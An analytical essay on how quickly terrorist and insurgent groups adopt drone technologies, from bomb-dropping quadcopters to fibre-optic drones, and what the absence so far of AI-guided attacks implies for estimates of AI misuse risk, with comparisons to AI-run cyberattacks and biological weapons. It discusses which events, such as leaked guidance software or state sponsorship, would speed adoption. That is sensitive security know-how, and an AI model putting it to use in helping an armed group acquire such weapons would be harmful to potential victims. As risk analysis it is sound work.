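| Suicide vests | No military model to copy | 1991 at the latest | 50 groups had made suicide attacks of some kind by 2006 | None |
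| Bomb-dropping consumer drones | On sale by 2013 | 2016 or early 2017 | 469 groups attacked with drones of some kind in the five years to 2025 | 3 to 4 years |
| FPV attack drones | 2023 | By June 2024 | At least six groups by June 2025 | 6 to 17 months |
| Fibre-optic drones | March to August 2024 | July 2025 | Routine for Hezbollah in 2026, occasional elsewhere | 11 to 16 months |
| Terminal guidance on drones | 2025 | None confirmed | None | 12 to 23 months so far |

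### How firm are the dates?

The dates for the two oldest weapons are commonly cited but approximate. Soviet engineers blew up buildings in occupied Kharkiv by radio in 1941, and the Provisional IRA was setting off bombs by radio by the early 1970s, though a smaller group may have done so earlier. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, killed former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi with an explosive belt in 1991. Horowitz's count of 50 groups covers every kind of suicide attack since Hezbollah's first in 1982, so fewer used vests.

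*On the Horizon* dates Islamic State's move to arming commercial drones to 2014 to 2018, and the group's drones first killed people in October 2016. The technique then spread slowly. JNIM dropped its first bombs from drones in Mali in September 2023, about seven years after those deaths, and Milnes and Lyammouri describe drone use by African armed groups as limited until mid-2024.

*On the Horizon* reports that Ukraine's production of FPV drones rose quickly during 2023, but the date of the first FPV attack there is uncertain. The War Zone's *Hezbollah Ramping Up FPV Drone Attacks On IDF In Lebanon* (2026) dates Hezbollah's use to 2024. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government, used them in autumn 2024. According to Lyammouri and Milnes's chronology, Islamic State's West African branch began using them in December 2024, JNIM in February 2025 and the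 FLA in June 2025. An FPV drone belonging to the sixth group, the Jalisco cartel, turned up around March 2025.

Sources disagree about when Russia first used fibre-optic drones. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, puts the first cases in March 2024, and CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* says spring. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) gives August 13, but that date comes from Russian sources and concerns one model. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates large-scale use to August. Russia most likely ran a few trials in the spring and began mass use in late summer.

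First use by a small actor is harder to date, because observers see only what reaches the news. Lyammouri and Milnes treat the raid on Niamey airport in January 2026 as the first time Islamic State's Sahel branch used drones. But Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, reports that the same branch used one-way drones at Eknewan, in Niger, in May 2025, in an attack that killed 64 soldiers. ADF Magazine described fibre-optic drones as untried in the Sahel, months after the FLA had them. Specialists could miss a drone's software more easily than its cable.

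### How do weapons and know-how travel?

New weapons technology reaches small actors most simply through the consumer market, where manufacturers develop the products. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues based their adoption curve on this channel. In Colombia, groups that began with cheap drones from city shops and websites now use FPV and fibre-optic models, according to Latin America Reports' *Colombia's top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*. The Guardian reported that nearly all the country's major armed groups were thought to have armed drones by 2025. The consumer market will probably do less to spread terminal guidance, because ordinary customers don't need drones that can hit a moving car.

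State sponsors can greatly shorten the wait. Hezbollah was the first insurgent group known to have a drone programme, which *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) credits to significant Iranian support. The Houthis claimed in 2018 that one of their drones had reached Dubai's airport, about 1,200 kilometres away, and by February 2024 American military intelligence put the range of their longest-range drone at 2,500 kilometres. *On the Horizon* attributes this mainly to Iran. It also cites reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent HTS about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators in late 2024. If those reports are right, HTS didn't need to spend months building the capability itself.

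Sponsorship is often disputed. Goxho (2026), in a policy brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, states as fact that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters to use fibre-optic drones. Dass calls such help alleged, and Kyiv denies it. In C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026), the military analyst Samuel Bendett suggests that Russian expertise may have reached Hezbollah through Iran, but also says that on FPV drones "they're learning themselves". Hezbollah released its first footage of a fibre-optic attack in late March 2026, eight months after the much poorer FLA had such drones. A rich sponsor evidently doesn't guarantee an early start, although Hezbollah may have had the weapon well before it released the footage.

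People who move between groups carry skills that are hard to write down. Dass reports the arrest of a Middle Eastern national who was helping the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate in Congo, to develop drones. Hussein Ghulam, the FLA commander who moved to JNIM, arrived in mid-2024, and JNIM's drone activity then increased. Its drone programme was already under way before he arrived, but he may have improved it. Colombian groups have also sent recruits to Ukraine, according to Ynet's *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones*.

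Alliances work in a similar way and can cross religious divides. The Houthis, who are Shia, passed drone expertise to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which is Sunni and which Dass says has used armed drones since 2023. Al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia, sent several hundred fighters to the Yemeni branch for training. In September 2024 Somali regional forces arrested seven men who were smuggling armed drones, apparently from the Houthis to al-Shabaab.

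Al-Shabaab had not attacked with an armed drone by October 2025, nearly six years after it used drones to coordinate and film an assault on an American base in Kenya. Its local rival, Islamic State's Somali branch, carried out an armed drone attack in January 2025. Good connections therefore don't determine when a group adopts a weapon, and al-Shabaab may have had other priorities.

Online material reaches the most people. Fenix Insight's *Rising use of one-way attack FPV drones by state and non-state actors* points out that groups could judge FPV drones from the huge amount of combat footage from Ukraine. Muresan (2026), in *From the Middle East to the Sahel*, describes encrypted channels run by Islamic State and al-Qaeda networks as the main way drone knowledge reaches their African affiliates. She argues that innovations from Yemen or Lebanon can reach Mali or Nigeria "within a matter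 of months". That may be true now, but dropping bombs from drones took years to spread.

Footage is also less helpful for copying guidance software than for copying earlier weapons. A viewer can see a cable trailing behind a drone and work out what it does, but a video of a self-guided hit looks much like a video of a hit steered by a pilot. It may persuade a commander that the technique works without showing the group's technicians how to reproduce it.

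### Why can groups follow each other within two months?

In the Sahel, the time between one group adopting a capability and another doing so has narrowed to as little as two months, according to Lyammouri and Milnes. Consistent with this, their chronology lists the West African branch's FPV-type drones at Wajiroko, Nigeria, in late December 2024 and JNIM's FPV drones over Djibo, Burkina Faso, the following February. But the first armed-drone strikes by JNIM and the FLA's predecessor were ten months apart. Two months is the shortest gap, so a typical one is presumably longer.

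They also estimate that each new capability takes months to years to prepare. JNIM prepared for about three months for its first bombing and about 14 months for its cross-border assault of June 2025, which combined drones with ground fighters. The FLA may have prepared for 20 months for Gao. Even if these estimates are much too high, a group could hardly master a rival's new weapon within two months of seeing it.

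Both groups were probably preparing at the same time, so the two-month gap measures how far apart they finished, not how long the second group took to learn. Islamic State's branch and JNIM belong to rival movements, so both probably took the idea from Ukraine rather than from each other. Lyammouri and Milnes think groups usually start on the next capability before they show the current one. They conclude that defenders who plan from past strikes are using information about eighteen months out of date.

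A first confirmed attack with terminal guidance could therefore be followed by several more within months, if other groups had already begun work.

### Is the delay unusual?

For FPV and fibre-optic drones, the lag to first use averaged about a year. If the wait for a first adopter of terminal guidance also averages a year, and adoption is equally likely in any month, the chance of seeing none is 37 percent after 12 months and 15 percent after 23 months. Neither figure is low enough to show that something special is holding groups back. By December 2027 the chance would be between 5 and 14 percent, and a continued absence would begin to need an explanation.

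The chance of seeing no adopter depends on the start date. The 2025 date comes from David Axe in Trench Art, but some Ukrainian units had already tried AI guidance widely from March 2024. Counting from then gives small actors 33 months and lowers the chance of seeing no adopter to about 6 percent. But Ukrainian soldiers abandoned that product after three months, so a militia was unlikely to rush to copy it, and 2025 seems the better start.

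An estimate based on preparation time is similar. If a group began work in 2025 and needed the 14 to 20 months that Lyammouri and Milnes estimate for the more demanding Sahelian operations, its first attack would come between March 2026 and August 2027. This range is only a rough guide, because writing and testing software is a different task from training pilots.

The table also omits weapons that small actors never managed to copy. Nearly seven decades after heat-seeking missiles first saw combat, insurgents still get them almost entirely from states. Terminal guidance also needs a sensor that follows a target. If it spreads as those missiles did, a two-year delay is not unusual, and it may never reach small actors without sponsors. If it spreads more like fibre-optic drones, small actors should have it soon. It probably falls between the two. Unlike a missile's seeker, guidance software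 runs on commercial components and costs nothing to copy, but a group can't check it by eye as it can a cable.

Onboard target selection is new and armies are still testing it, so small actors are not late in adopting it. The killings reported from Ukraine in 2024 happened in a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* attributes them to ten drones.

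ADF Magazine claims that terrorist groups have already used AI-powered drones in "some recent attacks" to find and attack targets without an operator. But it names no attack, and the claim may be a confused version of Milnes and Lyammouri's suggestion that JNIM uses offline AI to help its technicians. Autonomy Global's *AI-Enabled Terror* reports that defence assessments in Israel and elsewhere still describe such groups getting AI-guided armed drones as something that could happen soon.

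### What would shorten the wait?

The most important event would be the open sale of a cheap guidance module that works without expert adjustment. Islamic State needed three or four years to turn a consumer product into a weapon, but it had no experienced drone units when it began. Dozens of groups now have such units, and fitting a finished module would be a small change for them. The cheap kits that failed in Ukraine in 2024 show that low prices alone are not enough.

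A sponsor could close the gap even faster by supplying finished drones and people to operate them, as Ukraine reportedly did for HTS. Iran is the obvious candidate because it already supplies several groups. Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets, and Bendett thinks it may already have trained Iranian forces on some kinds of tactical drone. The delay would then depend more on a political decision than on engineering.

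Jamming could also push groups to adopt new weapons sooner. Colombia created a counter-drone battalion in October 2025 and has invested in jammers. In February 2026 the ELN tried to get past a base's electronic defences with fibre-optic drones, according to Garrison's personal newsletter, *Drone Warfare*. If both dates are right, the ELN responded within about four months, though Blanco Paz (2026) cautions in *Colombia Drone Warfare* that the extent of fibre-optic use there is unclear. The Kurdish PKK and groups in Myanmar have also used fibre-optic drones, according to Fenix Insight.

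All of these groups responded to jamming by using fibre-optic cable, so jamming is likely to lead small actors to adopt terminal guidance only where cable also fails. Fibre-optic drones are less mobile and must fly carefully so that the cable doesn't snag or break, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. A group that faced strong jammers and needed to hit moving targets in woodland, or beyond the length of its cables, would have the most reason to adopt terminal guidance first.

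## How should the gap change estimates of AI misuse risk?

The gap is a good reason to expect a delay between when AI can help make a physical weapon and when small actors use one. This reasoning applies poorly to cyberattacks, where AI has already changed what small actors do. The gap also has little bearing on how much harm a rare success could cause. People have been warning about terrorists with autonomous weapons since at least 2015, so some of the warnings can now be checked against what happened.

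### How have earlier warnings fared?

More than 34,000 people, including many AI researchers, have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Alvin Wilby, vice-president of research at the French defence company Thales, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in November 2017 (UK Parliament transcript). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described threats from technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (Ware, 2019) examined how terrorists might get autonomous weapons, and Russell returned to the subject in 2022.

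| Warning | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | States could deploy autonomous weapons | "Years, not decades" | Russia reportedly had one in use by 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Terrorists would eventually get them | None | No confirmed case |
| Wilby, 2017 | Rogue states or non-state actors would use AI against Britain | "Very near future" | No confirmed AI weapon from a small actor |
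| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | One person might launch many autonomous drones | Plausible by 2023 | No confirmed case |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Attackers would use machine learning in cyberattacks | "Soon" | Well documented |
| Ware, 2019 | Terrorists could realistically get autonomous weapons | "Imminent" threat | No confirmed case |
| Russell, 2022 | People could turn camera drones into autonomous weapons | Already possible | Russian freelancers were trying; no confirmed attack |

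The claims about technology were fairly accurate. The claims about terrorists are hard to call wrong, because most had no deadline. The signatories of the open letter also made their claim conditional on a sequence of events. They expected a major power to push ahead, others to race after it, and cheap mass production to follow, after which the weapons would reach the black market. By late 2026 Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its own targets but had not mass-produced it, so the events the signatories expected before terrorist use have only partly happened.

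Wilby's statement is the boldest. A member of the committee asked how realistic it was that non-state actors or rogue states would use lethal autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. Wilby answered a looser question, about "things we would label as having AI", and called their use an absolute certainty, citing a civilian drone used in 2015 to carry radioactive sand to the Japanese prime minister's office. That looser prediction had nearly come true already, but nine years is well past any "very near future" for the weapons the committee asked about. The BBC gave the public the stricter version in its headline, *Terrorists 'certain' to get killer robots, says defence giant*, which also left out the rogue states.

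Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. In one, a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and explodes beside her. The University of Cambridge (2018), where several of the researchers worked, nevertheless summarised their work as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. That forecast was right about drones, as ACLED's count of 469 groups shows, but pilots flew nearly all the drones.

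Ware's article is difficult to score because it concludes that a killer-robot attack is unlikely but the threat is imminent. It also relies on the earlier warnings, quoting both Wilby's remark and the 2018 study, so the warnings are not independent. They all concern the same event, so their failure so far should count as roughly one miss. That is weak evidence that experts on AI misuse are generally too alarmist.

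A forecast is more useful if it can be proved wrong. Fishman's March 2026 prediction of simple autonomous or semi-autonomous attacks "within the next few years" is roughly testable. It would be fair to call it wrong if none had happened by about 2030.

### Which step does AI change?

Most early warnings moved quickly from what AI made possible to what terrorists would do, but several things have to happen in between. The table lists these steps for autonomous drones, with invented shares for 500 armed groups that use drones, over one year.

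| Step | Question | Evidence that bears on it | Invented share | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does the group want to attack something that an autonomous drone would help it reach? | Its aims and past targets | 50% | 250 |
| Choice of method | Does it try an autonomous drone instead of a piloted one or a bomb? | Past choices, costs, jamming | 4% | 10 |
| Capability | Can it write or obtain software that works? | Tests of AI models, trials with human users | 10% | 1 |
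| Execution | Can it build, test and launch the drone before anyone stops it? | Arrests, field tests, recovered drones | 30% | 0.3 |
| Effect | How much harm does the attack do? | Casualties in similar attacks | | |

These shares imply 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years. If an average attack killed two people, the expected harm would be 0.6 deaths a year.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a shorter version of this chain for catastrophic terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by the success rate and severity. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both attempts and successes, but are less sure about severity because physical barriers remain. They stress that these judgements concern the direction of change, not its size, so the paper does not by itself support a large increase in risk estimates.

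Tests of AI models mainly provide evidence about the capability step. Suppose a new model raises the share of groups that can get working software from 10 to 50 percent. The expected number of attacks would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 a year. But even perfect software, available to everyone, would raise it only to 3 a year, because most groups would still not try and most of those that tried would still fail. A model's score on a drone test therefore does not by itself give the probability of an attack. Anthropic makes the same point about biology, writing that evaluations cannot show that anyone would use a capability to develop weapons.

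Capability can also affect the other steps. Cheap software makes autonomy more worthwhile, so more groups may choose it. If the number that tried rose from 10 to 30 and half of them could get working software, there would be 4.5 attacks a year, 15 times the starting figure. AI can also help a little with execution, as when the Yemeni weapons cell asked Claude why its rocket had failed. An analyst who changes only the capability figure after a new model comes out will probably underestimate its effect.

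Multiplying averages can also make the estimate too low. The groups that choose to try autonomous weapons are probably better at engineering than the rest. If the ten groups that tried had a 40 percent chance of getting working software, rather than the average 10 percent, there would be 1.2 attacks a year instead of 0.3. The chain helps two people find which figure they disagree about, but any error in the shares carries through to the result.

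### What does a record of zero rule out?

Nobody has confirmed that any of ACLED's 469 groups used onboard target selection. When no events occur in a set of cases, statisticians often use a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of cases to estimate how high the true rate could still be. Here that gives 0.64 percent per group over five years. If the true rate were any higher, there would be a more than 95 percent chance of at least one event among the 469 groups.

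This assumes that investigators would have confirmed every case. The table shows how the upper bound changes when they miss some, or when one case comes to light.

| Assumption | Upper bound for each group over five years | Number of groups at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirm every case and have found none | 0.64% | 3 |
| They confirm half of cases and have found none | 1.3% | 6 |
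| They confirm one case in ten and have found none | 6.4% | 30 |
| They confirm every case and have found one | 1.0% | 5 |

Under the definition at the start, the claim that small actors almost never use such weapons would be false if 23 groups had attacked with them. That many groups could plausibly have done so with no confirmed cases only if investigators confirmed fewer than about one case in eight. Detection could be that poor, since it is hard to tell a self-guided drone from a piloted one, but soldiers and journalists often examine these groups' attacks.

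The bound applies to a single group, and the risk across all 469 groups could be much higher. If each group's true risk were only a tenth of the bound, 0.064 percent, the chance that at least one would do it within five years would still be about 26 percent.

The calculation also relies on two assumptions that are probably false. The first is that the groups are independent. They copy each other and buy from the same companies, so a single event, such as the sale of a reliable guidance module, could change the behaviour of many at once. If the 469 groups behave like 50 independent cases, the upper bound rises to about 6 percent. The second assumption is that the rate stays constant over time. Before 1982, a similar calculation would have given a misleadingly low rate for suicide bombing.

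The five-year calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. For most of those years, AI models could not write working flight software, so that period reveals little about the present. If only the last year is informative, the record can rule out only rates above 0.64 percent a year, whereas the five-year calculation seemed to rule out rates above about 0.13 percent. A rate of 0.64 percent a year would produce about 15 groups with autonomous weapons over the next five years. Even that limit is too low, because many of the 469 groups did not fly drones in the last year.

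The groups also differ a great deal in capability. A militia that once dropped a grenade from a camera drone was never likely to develop target recognition, and counting hundreds of such militias makes the bound look tighter than it is. If only the 20 best-equipped groups matter, zero cases is consistent with a risk of up to about 14 percent per group over five years.

What the record can do is separate some accounts of the risk from others. Consider three simple ones:

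- **Already easy.** Since 2021, groups have been able to get autonomous weapons without much trouble and have wanted them, so 5 percent would have used one within five years.
- **Never.** Groups have no use for them, and this will not change.
- **Later.** Groups could not get them cheaply before 2026 but will adopt them quickly once they can.

If groups had found autonomous weapons easy to get and worth having, about 23 of them would have used one. Even if investigators confirmed only half of these cases, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking the three accounts equally likely should therefore almost rule out "already easy". "Never" and "later" would each end up at about 50 percent, because both predict a record of zero.

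Anyone whose estimate of AI misuse risk implied that small actors would already be using autonomous weapons should lower it. The record so far barely changes an estimate in which the risk rises after 2026. That estimate has to be judged by other evidence, such as how quickly small actors have copied other weapons and how well the software now works.

### Why did AI change cyberattacks first?

Cyberattacks have shown no comparable gap. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026 it reported that this use of AI had spread to every class of actor it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations it described, AI ran the attack directly or coordinated it, while people chose the victims and reviewed the stolen data.

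Some of the attackers were clearly small actors. One criminal used software to download 1.8 million mobile apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third case, the attackers were stealing data in bulk within hours of gaining access.

The order of events would have surprised the Lords committee. In the same 2017 session as Wilby, the roboticist Noel Sharkey told its members not to worry too much about AI cyberwar yet. The winner of a contest for automated hacking systems, held by the Pentagon's research agency, had gone on to finish last against human hackers. Brundage and colleagues were more accurate in 2018, when they found no publicly documented AI-based attacks but expected them soon. They also cited a survey in which 62 percent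 of people at a security conference expected AI attacks within twelve months.

Several differences explain why attackers adopted AI sooner for hacking than for weapons. The most important is that a hacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. A hacker who tries 10,000 systems with a success rate of one in 1,000 can expect ten successes. A group with ten drones and the same success rate has about a 1 percent chance of at least one hit, and it loses the drones. The hacker also learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, while a group whose drone disappeared behind a hill may never find out why.

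Hackers also did not have to change their methods much to use AI. Criminals were already searching the internet for weak systems, and AI let them do it faster. In terms of the chain, they hardly had to choose a method. A group that replaces its pilots with software changes its methods much more.

Tests of AI models also provide evidence about more of the chain for cyberattacks than for drone attacks. A test in which a model breaks into a computer network closely resembles a real attack, which also consists of software acting on other people's computers, so it covers capability and much of execution. A test of drone software leaves out the aircraft, the explosives and the weather. An analyst should therefore worry more about a given score on a cyber test than about the same score on a drone test.

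Anthropic chose its most notable cases and sees only attackers who use its own models, so its report shows which kinds of actor have adopted AI but not what share of attackers have. One case of each kind is still enough to show that such actors can carry out AI-run attacks, and no equivalent case exists for autonomous weapons.

AI-run hacking could also shorten the delay for weapons. One group that Anthropic described and linked to Russian state espionage stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how it worked. Russia has its own drone programme and may have gained only a little, but a militia with no programmers would gain more if a criminal stole similar software and sold it. Ware listed three ways terrorists might get autonomous weapons: their own development, sales and leaks. Leaks have become more plausible since 2019 because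 the skill needed to break into a company is now much easier to obtain. There is no public evidence that a small actor has obtained guidance software this way.

### Does the lesson carry over to biological weapons?

Biological weapons resemble autonomous drones more than cyberattacks, because a person who has learned the theory from an AI model still needs materials, a laboratory, practical experience and a way to spread the agent. CSIS lists these as major constraints that most terrorist groups would need considerable expertise and money to overcome. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a great deal of money, but its biological programme still failed. Kempkey and colleagues add that groups with close ties to local people have reason not to kill indiscriminately.

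AI misuse will probably also lag behind AI capability. An evaluation showing that a model can answer expert questions about viruses does not show that a novice could make a virus with the model's help. But there are three reasons to discount the risk less than for drones.

Hundreds of groups have used drones, but very few have seriously tried to cause mass death with a pathogen, so the record on pathogens is much thinner. If ten serious attempts had all failed, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate would still be about 26 percent per attempt, which is too high to be reassuring.

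A group that wants to destroy a truck has proven alternatives to an autonomous drone, but there is no cheap, familiar way to kill hundreds of thousands of people. The preference for proven methods therefore offers less protection against the few people who want to do that. CSIS regards nihilistic individuals and apocalyptic cults as the bigger danger.

The third reason is severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 50 percent chance of an autonomous drone attack that kills five people, and one chance in 10,000 that a small actor releases a pathogen that kills a million. The expected toll is 2.5 deaths a year from the drones and 100 from the pathogen. If an analyst cut the pathogen's probability by 90 percent because of the drone record, its expected toll would still be 10 deaths a year, four times that of the drones. CSIS, which is otherwise sceptical of alarming claims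 about AI and terrorism, accepts that small probabilities of catastrophe justify "sustained vigilance". But nobody can measure so small a probability for an event that has never happened, and an estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

Direct evidence about AI and small actors in biology is scarce. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of AI use that could support biological weapons work, but the users were working scientists, several at state-linked institutions, and the company did not claim that any meant harm. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases did not show an imminent biological threat.

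Anthropic says that the models it tested in 2025 were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

### How much do the cautious and the worried disagree?

The main advocates of restraint in estimating the risk are CSIS, and Broekaert and Clarke. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative, through propaganda, fraud and somewhat more competent attackers, and thinks worst-case speculation has shaped many claims. Broekaert and Clarke object to the common assumption that extremists adopt every new technology quickly and with devastating results. They conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but increases the severity of likelier ones only moderately. They do not think the worst cases can be ignored, and they warn that small gains in efficiency can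 add up.

Fishman is more worried, mainly about simple attacks, and thinks discussion of superintelligence and new pathogens has drawn attention away from them. He also warns against taking comfort from delay. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was not using social media, and three years later it was using it in earnest. This is a fair warning that an absence can end quickly, but social media was free and a failed post had no serious consequences, so using it resembles hacking more than building a weapon.

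Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue more generally in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that when many people can use a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause great harm. If 10,000 people each have one chance in 10,000 of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 63 percent. CSIS's conclusions about typical groups, which are the strength of its argument, therefore do not settle the question. The paper's argument is strongest where one person can do everything alone, which is increasingly true of hacking and much less true of an attack with many drones.

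The two sides disagree most about which weapons groups will choose. CSIS expects groups to stay mostly with guns and bombs, while Fishman expects many to accept crude autonomous weapons. Suppose the software in the invented chain works for half of the groups that try it. If CSIS is right and only 1 percent of interested groups choose autonomy, there are about 0.4 attacks a year. If Fishman is right and 12 percent choose it, there are 4.5.

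Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one attack within three years would be about two in three. The numbers are made up, but they show that a first autonomous attack could happen within a few years, as Fishman expects, while such attacks remain a tiny part of terrorism, as CSIS expects.

A first attack would probably not be very deadly. Russell thinks a small number of drones, autonomous or piloted, might raise deaths in attacks on civilians from tens to hundreds. His worst estimates, tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions, are for very large swarms. He points out that companies already fly more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones at once in displays, and that special-purpose chips could shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres.

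Autonomy removes the need for thousands of pilots, but a group would still need factories or a state supplier to launch a swarm of thousands of drones. Better software therefore has a large effect on the likelihood of a first attack but a much smaller one on the likelihood of a massive attack, so analysts should estimate the two separately.

The first confirmed attack should by itself raise estimates only modestly. If groups were independent, one case would raise the upper bound from 0.64 percent to about 1 percent. How the group got its weapon would matter more. If it relied on one gifted engineer who then died or went to prison, other groups would find it hard to repeat the attack. If it used a product on open sale, or software that anyone could copy, many groups could do the same within months, and the estimate should rise much further.
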